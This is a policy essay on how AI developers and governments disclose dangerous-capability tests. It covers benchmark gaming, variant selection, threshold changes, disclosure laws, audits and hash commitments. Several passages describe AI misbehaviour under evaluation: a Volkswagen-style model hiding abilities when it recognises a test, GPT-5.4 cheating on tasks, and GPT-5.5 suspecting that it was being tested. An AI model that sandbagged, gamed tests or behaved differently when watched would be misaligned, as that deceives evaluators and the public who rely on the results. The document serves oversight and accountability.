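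A decoy version is a near-copy of a test with some details changed so that the correct answers change too. A model that gives the old answer to the new question has probably memorized it. Epoch AI accidentally created something like a decoy when it published a problem that contained a mistake. Epoch found that several models had correctly answered the question as written, which suggests that they were working it out and not reciting the published answer. Decoys are easy to make and can be public, but they detect only memorized answers, so they would not expose a developer that had trained a model on thousands of similar questions.

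### Gaming and honest improvement

Training a model on questions similar to those in a test can be legitimate, just as students prepare for exams with practice problems, provided it improves the model's ability as well as its score. A model trained to write better code should also do better on coding problems from projects its developer has never seen. Training it to guess what SWE-bench's flawed checks require will raise only its SWE-bench score.

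Developers often have an incentive to get a low score on dangerous-capability tests. Removing hazardous virology from the training data makes a model safer if the model then cannot help with it. Training the model to fail the published questions would produce the same score but leave the knowledge in place, so the model would only look safer. An evaluator could distinguish the two models by asking new questions on the same subject.

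A developer can game a test without training on its questions. The forum discussion *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* includes the argument that a developer gains an advantage if it can run a private test whenever it likes. It can try a change, keep it if the score goes up, and repeat. After enough rounds, the model will be somewhat better suited to that test than to the wider subject, even if nobody has deliberately cheated.

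Choosing among model variants has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 50%, and chance typically moves each measured score by about five percentage points. On average, the best variant will score about 58% and the worst about 42%. If the rule-out threshold is 45%, any single variant has about a 16% chance of scoring below it, but there is about an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will. The developer could release that variant and truthfully report a score below the threshold.

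Developers have good reasons to train several variants, and one may really be safer than the rest. Retesting the chosen variant on new questions would show whether it is. In the example, its score would probably return to about 50%, while the score of a truly less capable variant would stay low. Readers therefore need to know how many variants a developer tested and whether the published score comes from the test used to choose among them.

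They also need to know which variant a score belongs to. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that when Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10% of FrontierMath, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and may have given it more computing time or better tools. FrontierMath had also grown from 180 problems to 290. Given these differences, the gap is not evidence of gaming. But customers who relied on the announcement got a model that was weaker at math than they expected, and in a test for a dangerous capability the same confusion could hide a risk.

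### Volkswagen's test mode

US regulators measured car exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected these tests from signs such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position, and then ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, the software cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the excess with portable equipment and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the deception to regulators in 2015. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

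The published schedule made cheating easier, but it also helped expose the cheating, because researchers could show that the same cars passed the standard test and failed on ordinary roads. Regulators kept the emission limits public and added less predictable testing, including tests on public roads in Europe.

An AI developer could copy Volkswagen by training a model to hide an ability whenever a prompt resembled a known test. This would be harder to prove than Volkswagen's cheating, because investigators could read Volkswagen's instructions in the car's software. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In both cases, the best check is to compare results on the known test with results under realistic conditions that the developer could not predict, which is how Volkswagen was caught.

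### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Bank regulators have argued for years about how much of a test to publish. The Federal Reserve tests annually whether the largest US banks could survive a severe recession, and uses the results to set how much capital they must hold. It has long published the scenario, usually in February, but applied it to the banks' balance sheets from the previous December, so banks could not rearrange them in response. Until recently it only partially described the models that estimate losses under the scenario. Defenders of this secrecy say that if banks had the full models, they would move money into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and that if they all did so, one mistake could endanger the whole system. Banking groups, which sued the Fed in December 2024, reply that the results bind them like a regulation, and that they cannot challenge errors in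 a model they cannot see. The Fed has moved toward the banks' position. In October 2025 it published detailed documentation of its models and proposed to invite public comment on the scenarios every year, and on major changes to the models before using them, over the objection of one of its governors, Michael Barr. In February 2026 it adopted that year's scenarios after public comment and froze the capital requirements based on the test until 2027 to allow time to correct the models. Its formal policy at that point still dated from 2019 and required much less disclosure about the models than the Fed had already made.

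## What laws require developers to publish, and what governments keep secret

Most dangerous-capability tests belong to AI developers, so a government that wants the details made public has to require developers to publish them. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, designs its own bank stress tests and can decide how much of them to publish. California, New York and the European Union have all written disclosure rules for AI developers since 2025. Governments also test models themselves, and they disclose less about some of those tests than developers disclose about any test in their model reports.

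### Summaries and redactions in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, these companies must publish two kinds of document. One is a framework, a general policy that covers, among other things, how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The other is a transparency report, due by the time the developer releases a new or substantially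 modified model. It must include summaries of:

- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- other steps the developer took to follow its framework

A system card that contains these summaries satisfies the requirement. But the law does not define a summary, and a developer could argue that two sentences are enough: "We tested whether the model could give expert help with biological weapons. We concluded that it could not." The law does not require developers to publish the scenario, the number of items, the scoring rule or how they elicited the model's capabilities. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practices.

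A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the removed text for five years, but it does not have to show that text to anyone. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it requires an outside review of some heavily redacted reports.

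Like Anthropic's policy, the redaction rules do not cover details that a developer never included, such as the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

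The public learns even less about models that a developer uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The developer sends a summary of its risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

### How the threshold clause got weaker

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required much more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a July 16 hearing, that the bill focused on testing procedures and risk reduction, while developers' own reports were organized around thresholds. For example, Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The committee argued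 that thresholds show how a developer judges risk, and that outside experts could test models against them to check the developer's claims. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add thresholds to the bill.

The table compares the bill as the committee proposed to amend it in July with the final law.

| Subject | July 2025 amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The thresholds themselves, how the developer will assess them, and what it will do if a model reaches one | How the developer approaches defining and assessing thresholds, and applying safeguards based on the results |
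| A model's result | Whether the model reached a threshold, and what the developer did about it | A summary of the results |
| Reasoning | Why the evidence leads to the stated result | No specific duty |
| Repeatability | How far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No specific duty |
| Outside evaluators | Their access, their independence and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
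| Audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

Under the July version, a developer would also have had to tell the state's attorney general the first time a model reached one of its thresholds. By September 11, most of the July requirements were gone. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), explains that the bill had been narrowed in response to its opponents. The changes included dropping the audits, simplifying the disclosure requirements, making assessments of internal models confidential and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

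The July wording would probably have required a developer to publish a threshold figure like the 2.8 in Anthropic's bioweapons trial. The final wording requires only the developer's approach to thresholds, so a developer can write that it sets them by consulting experts and comparing models with human performance, without revealing what score would count as dangerous.

Even the July wording would not have guaranteed a numerical threshold, because a threshold can be described in words. Anthropic's current CB-2 threshold, for instance, is whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. The committee also somewhat overestimated what outsiders could do with a published threshold. They would need the same test and scoring rule to test a model against it, and many of the tests are private.

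### New York's duty to keep repeatable records

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act. It required a developer to record its specific tests and their results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep these records for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years.

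This duty would have been valuable even though it did not require publication, because a developer would have had to preserve the test items, the answer key and the tools. An investigator could then have rerun the test years later if the developer had also kept the model. However, the duty applied only "as and when reasonably possible".

The same bill gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division a right to see the developer's safety protocol on request, redacted only where federal law required it. The protocol had to describe the testing procedure in detail. State officials could therefore have read passages that the developer had removed from the public version as trade secrets.

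Neither provision remains in the law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite with legislators, and said the result built on California's law to create a common benchmark. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the whole earlier article with a near copy of SB 53 that has the same four summaries, grounds for redaction and five-year rule.

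The two laws differ slightly in wording. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds, while California's law uses only the words "describes how". More importantly, New York creates an office within its financial regulator that can write rules, including further reporting or publication requirements. The office could use this power to restore the duty to keep repeatable records, or to require developers to publish their thresholds, but it doesn't have to do either.

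A common standard saves developers from writing two reports and makes the reports easier to compare. That is a better reason for New York's new transparency report than for dropping its record-keeping duty. The records would have stayed with the developer, so keeping the duty would not have created a second public format.

Both versions of the act also leave out companies that build on other people's models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a business that only uses a model, hosts it or builds applications on it is not a frontier developer under the amended act. A company that builds better tools for someone else's model, such as the tools that raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores on software flaws, does not have to report what the model can do with them.

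### The European model report

The European Union asks developers for far more detail than American states do, but most of it goes to a regulator instead of the public. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

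By the time a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it gives a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. For tests that bear on systemic risk, the report has to contain all relevant results and describe the tasks, how the developer scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. It also compares the scores with human baselines where these exist. The report covers much of what STREAM recommends disclosing, but the public does not see it.

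The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection keeps developers from choosing flattering examples, but five samples will usually miss a rare fault. If 16.4% of a test's problems were flawed, as in SWE-bench Verified, five random ones would include at least one flawed problem about 59% of the time (1 − 0.836⁵). If only 5% were flawed, the chance would fall to 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 59 would raise that chance to 95%. Somebody would still have to recognize the flaw.

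Developers normally set thresholds by defining tiers of risk in a separate framework document, which the AI Office also receives. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. In the model report, the developer explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, including its safety margin, and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are similar to the evidence that would change a developer's mind, which no developer published in the 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues graded.

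The developer has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include a high-level description of the results and safeguards, but the developer can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer does not have to publish a summary if the model qualifies as at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

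The Code therefore relies on the AI Office having enough skilled staff to read these reports and being willing to act on them. An outside biologist who might spot a badly designed virology test will probably never see it. But developers have much less reason to leave out hazardous or commercially sensitive details, because the AI Act requires officials to keep them confidential.

### Illinois and the case for audits

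Illinois adds something that neither California nor New York requires. Under the state's SB 315, developers will face an audit duty from 2028.

The audit requirement that California dropped would have given an independent auditor access to any materials reasonably necessary for the job. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and listed any places where the protocol was too vague to judge compliance. The attorney general would have received a high-level summary within 30 days.

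The second check penalizes vagueness. It is hard to show that a developer has broken a promise only to "weigh all the evidence", but an auditor could report that the promise was too vague to check. A developer that sets a foolish threshold and follows it faithfully would still pass this kind of audit. For example, an auditor who checked only compliance would not have objected to Anthropic's danger threshold of 5, which no model could have reached in the company's bioweapons trial.

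### One blacked-out number

The following table compares what the disclosure rules require for each part of a test.

| Rules | Scenario | Scoring | Threshold | Result | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only as part of a summary | No specific duty | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds | Summary | Public |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Enough detail to repeat the test | Enough detail to repeat the test | No specific duty | Recorded | Developer's own files; state officials could request the safety protocol |
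| RAISE Act from 2027 | Only as part of a summary | No specific duty | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds, "in detail" | Summary | Public |
| EU Code, full model report and framework | Description of the tasks, at least five random samples per test | Description of the method | Measurable risk tiers and safety margin | All relevant results | AI Office |
| EU Code, public summary | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | High-level description, if necessary | Public |

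In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to conclude that a model lacks a biological capability if it scores below 55% on a test of laboratory advice. The model scores 58%. The developer then raises the threshold to 60% and writes in its published report that the model "scored below our rule-out threshold of ██%". It cites public safety to justify the redaction.

California law did not require the developer to mention a number. The developer could have written only that the model "scored below our threshold", and it would have had no redaction to explain. Because it blacked out the number, it must describe what it removed, for example as "a percentage". Public safety is a weak reason for this redaction, since the figure contains no biology, but nobody has a routine duty to check the reason given.

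The redaction rule requires the developer to keep the 60% figure for five years, but it does not cover the original 55%, which never appeared in the report. If the 55% was in the developer's published framework, raising it might count as a material modification, which the developer must publish and justify within 30 days. If it was only in an internal test plan, readers would not learn that it had changed. The attorney general might argue that the report was misleading, but would first have to learn of the change, most likely from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation.

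New York's law of 2027 would lead to the same result unless the new office adopted stricter rules. Under the 2025 version, state officials could have asked for the safety protocol and seen any threshold in it. They could also have used the developer's records to have the test repeated, but a score of about 58% would not alone have shown that the threshold had changed.

The AI Office would see the score of 58%. If the threshold was part of the developer's framework, the office would also see the 60% threshold and a record of when and why it had changed. The public might still read only that the risk was acceptable. An auditor in Illinois could find the original threshold by comparing dated versions of the test plan, if the audit covered the plan as well as the published documents.

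None of these rules would reliably reveal to the public that a developer had moved a threshold after seeing the score. STREAM would, because it calls for developers to state when they set a threshold, but it is voluntary.

### The confidential American framework

The US federal government now reviews models before their release under rules it has not published. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for this (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*). On August 3, the White House announced that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White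 House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

Some details of the framework have come out through the press. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the framework concerns cybersecurity risks and that the White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top products of American developers. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* says it is still secret which companies are covered, what the criteria for evaluating a model are, and which "trusted partners" get early access.

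CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results, or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". The public therefore knows that Astra was reviewed, but not what the reviewers tested, what they found or what results would have worried them.

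The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works there on election security, told CBS that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. The framework is voluntary, not law, but the government has other ways to put pressure on developers. De Mooy writes that in the weeks before the framework was due, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. She thinks developers probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. If so, the framework works much like a licensing rule, and there is a strong objection to keeping it secret.

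Secrecy also affects competition, because a company that has read the criteria can prepare for them, while a smaller rival may not know whether its model is covered. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that bigger companies got, and describes a coalition from the left and right that wants the framework published.

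The White House did not respond to CBS's repeated requests for comment. Semafor's columnist suggested that the reviews are secret because their real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack and defense, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubts there is much to hide, because the science of testing AI is so immature.

The first argument is a good reason to keep some findings secret. If reviewers learn that a model can break into a widely used program, publishing the details before anyone has fixed the program would be reckless. But it gives little reason to hide which companies are covered or what kinds of ability trigger a review. The second argument is a reason to publish the tests, since outside experts could help improve an immature test if they could read it.

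De Mooy notes that in export controls, the government has for decades published the technical limits that determine whether a product needs review, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes similar public limits for AI, based on computing power or capabilities.

The comparison works better for computing power than for capabilities. A manufacturer knows the length of an encryption key from its own design, but a developer has to test its model to find out whether it can carry out a cyberattack. A public capability threshold would therefore need at least an outline of the test and its scoring rule. The government could publish that and still keep the individual tasks secret, much as SecureBio does with its virology questions.

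Attempts to force disclosure had not succeeded by early November 2026. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on September 3 that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework, amid allegations that it could be used to hide corruption. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined in writing to give the group key documents, and the framework remained unpublished.

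### Nuclear tests that even the developer cannot see in full

The law can prevent a developer from publishing details of tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data", which is classified from the moment it exists, without anyone having to mark it secret. A model's correct answer could therefore be classified, and so could the answer key needed to grade it.

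Information assembled from public sources can cause the same problem. In 1979, the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had based on unclassified material and interviews. The government dropped the case that September after other publications printed similar information. A developer that wanted to publish a nuclear test question with the hazardous parts blacked out could not safely decide alone whether the remaining text still revealed too much.

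In the same 2025 system card that describes its bioweapons trial, Anthropic wrote that it did not run its own nuclear and radiological tests, leaving them to the government. Since February 2024, it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA tested the models and gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic did not publish the results.

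Readers of the card therefore learned nothing about the scenarios, scoring, thresholds or scores, and Anthropic knew only some of these details. An advantage of this arrangement is that the NNSA has experts and information that no company has, and no commercial interest in a model's release. But if the NNSA did a poor job of drawing out the model's capabilities, neither Anthropic nor an ordinary outside reviewer could have noticed, because only someone with the right security clearance could check the test.

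In 2024, OpenAI instead tested its o1 model's nuclear knowledge using only unclassified information and published the results. It acknowledged that this limited the tests, and that a full assessment would require working with the Department of Energy. Readers can examine such tests more easily, but the tests leave out much of the knowledge that would distinguish a dangerous model from one with broad knowledge of public material.

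Developers can publish useful test results while keeping sensitive details secret. In August 2025, Anthropic described a classifier it had built with the NNSA to detect conversations about building nuclear weapons. The NNSA had supplied a list of warning signs at a level of classification that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's engineers. The engineers used the list to write more than 300 artificial test prompts, on which the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. Anthropic published the size of the test, how it was made and both error rates, but not the list. The figures measure the safeguard but not what the model could do without it.

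The disclosure laws let developers withhold classified material. California and New York allow redactions for national security, and in the EU, developers do not have to give the AI Office information that national security laws bar them from sharing. The AI Office may therefore know much more about a model's biological test results than about its nuclear ones.

### What the British institute publishes

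AISI also works with secret information but publishes much more than its American counterparts have about the new framework. In 2024, it said it would publish some results but keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It has since released accounts that outsiders can interpret, including one of its simulated network attack.

AISI's approach has varied with the subject and over time. In May 2024, it published results for five models but identified them only by colors, such as Red and Purple. It tested their knowledge of chemistry and biology with more than 600 private questions written by experts. Readers could see how capable the best models were in general, but could not use the results to check any developer's safety claims. In the later account of the network attack, AISI named the models, so readers can check developers' claims against the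 results.

AISI does not approve or block releases, so it has no need to state what score would be unacceptable, and its accounts therefore don't solve the problem of thresholds. It also chooses what to publish, so when it publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell why.

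## Ways to check a test without publishing it

Private organizations also test models before release, and some publish detailed findings. In 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-5.5 and later to GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio published its own account of each assessment, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's model reports.

SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off. According to SecureBio, the later version scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with the two versions. But the model was still trained to refuse some requests, and it refused so often on a set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. SecureBio wrote that it had not systematically tried to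 break the safeguards, so it did not know whether they would stop a determined user.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" variant, which had neither external filters nor trained refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version OpenAI intended to launch refused outright a task about getting genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. The railfree variant usually evaded one commercial screening program, although by a known method that an attacker would find inconvenient. SecureBio would not have found this ability by testing only the launch version.

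SecureBio's two accounts also show why readers need to know which version a score belongs to. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World Class Bio, a test of very rare expert knowledge. SecureBio later put GPT-5.5 about nine points below GPT-5.6 Sol's 68%, which implies a score of about 59%. A later version of GPT-5.5, different testing software or a different treatment of refusals could explain the difference between GPT-5.5's two scores.

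### SecureBio's rules and AEF-1

SecureBio bases its practice on AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments that it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum is a network of independent testing organizations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an announcement of the forum's public launch, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND (a research organization) and AVERI (an institute that promotes AI auditing).

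SecureBio says that when it applies the standard, it asks the developer for a version of the model close to the planned release and another without safeguards. Its public report names the versions it received and states whether its access was insufficient for any part of the assessment. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls its own analysis. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money, but it always discloses which. It never accepts payment that depends on the results.

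SecureBio publishes its report alongside the developer's, to keep its findings from being taken out of context, and corrects any errors it later discovers.

These are good rules, but SecureBio itself judges whether it has followed them. A reader can check whether a report includes access dates, for example, but not whether the developer phoned to press for changes.

### From a reassurance to an attestation

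A developer might write that "independent experts reviewed our tests and had no major concerns". This is only a reassurance, because the experts could have spent six months with the raw data or an hour with a slide presentation. To be worth more, an attestation has to state four things:

- what the reviewers saw, including the model version, its safeguards, the dates, and any items, logs and scoring rules
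- what the developer refused to show them, and how this limited their conclusions
- who paid them, and on what terms
- who could change or block their publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline. The payment never depends on the results, but an assessor may still hope for another contract, so readers should know about it.

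OpenAI also reviewed and approved assessors' publications, to protect confidential information and check facts. It published illustrative excerpts from its contracts, one of which requires the assessor to get written approval before publishing any research from the work. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version OpenAI has not released publicly. OpenAI would not release a version without safeguards, so it could keep control of the most important results about dangerous capabilities even after releasing the ordinary version.

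Under the same excerpts, the terms of the contract are also confidential, so an assessor bound by them could need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had a veto. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the clauses itself, but it did not say which assessors had signed them. SecureBio's policy bars developers from removing unfavorable findings. OpenAI seems to have respected this, since SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5's refusals sometimes still contained part of the solution. Anthropic also had a general veto over METR's reviews, and METR disclosed the terms in them.

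For the invented test of 50 laboratory protocols, a useful attestation could be quite short:

> We read all 50 questions, the answer key and the logs of every run the developer gave us. The developer counted a question as correct only if all four parts were right. It set the 60% threshold before the first run we saw. We asked for the logs of earlier model versions and did not receive them, so we cannot say how the developer chose this version. The developer paid us a fixed fee. It could not block this statement but could remove trade secrets from it, and it removed nothing.

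This discloses no biology, but it gives readers a reason for doubt, since the developer may have picked the released version because it scored low.

### A second test and a check of the first

SecureBio mostly runs its own tests rather than checking those of developers. The Frontier Model Forum calls running a separate test a "robustness" assessment, because it examines a safety claim by another method. An outside test can show that a model is more capable than its developer thought, but not that the developer changed a scoring rule or ran its own test five times.

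That requires what the Forum calls confirmation. Reviewers can rerun a developer's test. They can study its design, which shows whether the test measures the right ability but not whether anyone ran it correctly. Or they can examine the whole argument from results to decision, including the thresholds. However, the documents may describe what the developer intended rather than what it did.

OpenAI used the second approach for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download and modify. It wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the retraining, so OpenAI gave reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others. Readers can learn more from such a record than from a statement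 that the reviewers approved.

An attestation can work whatever the reason for secrecy, if the reviewer can keep a secret and, for classified material, has the right clearance. The public has to trust the reviewer, and how much they do should depend on how much the reviewer could have discovered.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

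The table applies their scale to a developer that misreports its scoring. The costs are very uncertain estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Access | Could it detect misreported scoring? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with one system, plus limited private information | Probably not | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Yes, if auditors sample the test and the developer does not falsify records | $1 million or more |
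| AAL-3 | Years, with authority to examine any system or decision | Yes, in most cases | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Yes, even if the developer tampers with records | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose the invented developer reports a score of 52% and says it gave partial credit, when it required all four parts to be right. An AAL-1 auditor would run other tests on the model and accept the developer's description of this one. An AAL-2 auditor who reran the test as described would get about 85% and realize something was wrong.

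But AAL-2 auditors rerun only a sample of tests. If a developer misreports one of its 20 tests and auditors rerun five at random, they have a 25% chance of including the misreported one. If it misreports three, the chance of including at least one is about 60%. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 to catch sloppiness and the selective reporting of favorable results, but not sophisticated fraud. Auditors would normally need AAL-3 to catch a developer that lies and prepares its records to support the lie.

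Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-1 already achievable. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, if companies and funders invested enough. SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 resembles part of an AAL-1 audit, though it was short even for that.

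The price of AAL-2 is a weak objection for companies with revenues in the billions. It is harder to find auditors who understand both the tests and the biology, and who don't depend on a handful of AI companies for their income. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

They also want an "auditor of auditors", an oversight body that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. This would help because evaluators such as SecureBio judge their own compliance. But the body would also need access to the confidential material, or it could check only whether the auditors had completed the required paperwork.

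### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 29, 2026) contains much more about testing than about auditors' independence. OpenAI wants each report to state which claim the test supports. A test of the most a model can do should use the best tools a capable user would have, while a comparison of two models should test both under the same conditions. Scores from such a comparison may understate what a model can do, so they may not support a claim that it lacks an ability.

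OpenAI asks evaluators to report the tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and to check for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken questions and deliberate underperformance. Such checks can change a result substantially. When METR read through GPT-5.4's runs and discounted the cheating, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about six.

A reassuring test result may need a caveat if the model's reasoning shows suspicion that it is being tested. The research organization Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it showed no sign of underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate suspicion that its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the runs without the threat. OpenAI recommends reporting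 both findings.

OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If a cyberattack costs $500 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker would pay $10,000 on average for each success. That is little for a well-funded group, even though the low success rate may make the attack look harmless. The calculation assumes that the attacker can keep trying with the same chance of success each time.

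This advice is better than AEF-1, as SecureBio summarizes it, at covering what the reviewers tested. It does not cover who paid, what access the developer refused or who could block publication, so an evaluator could follow it and still leave readers unable to tell how independent the work was. It also does not ask for the score that would have changed the conclusion. Disclosure is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so evaluators may leave out details, and OpenAI does not ask them to mark each omission.

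### Committing to a threshold

A developer can keep its threshold private and still prove later that it did not change the number, using a technique cryptographers call a commitment. The technique relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length code. With SHA-256, a common choice, the code has 64 characters.

1. The developer writes down its scoring rule and threshold, for example "All four parts must be right, one attempt per question, capability absent below 60%". It adds a long random string.
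2. It calculates the hash of the whole document.
3. Before testing, it publishes the hash with the names of the test and the model, and keeps the document private.
4. After testing, it shows the document to a reviewer, who calculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

If the two hashes match, the document is the same one the developer had when it published the hash. Changing "60%" to "65%" would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 hash.

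The random string keeps outsiders from guessing the document's contents. Without it, someone who knew the rest of the wording could try all 101 whole-number thresholds from 0% to 100% and see which one gave the published hash. A 128-bit random string has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, too many to try.

Scientists used a weaker version of this idea before computers. In 1610, Galileo circulated a jumble of letters to establish his claim to a discovery without revealing it. The letters encoded his observation of what looked like two companions of Saturn, but Johannes Kepler rearranged them into a message about two moons of Mars. Galileo's method was not binding, because the same letters could stand for more than one claim. A modern hash solves that problem, but several others remain.

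The most serious weakness of publishing a document's hash before a test is that the developer can commit to several conflicting documents. Suppose it writes four, with thresholds of 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%, and publishes each one's hash in a different place. The model scores 58%, and the developer shows the reviewer only the document with the 60% threshold. The hash matches and the date is right, but the developer chose the threshold after seeing the score.

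The remedy is a public register that accepts one commitment for each test and model version. A developer with a good reason to change a threshold can add a new entry and explain why, but the old entry remains. The reviewer should insist on seeing every document the developer has registered for the test.

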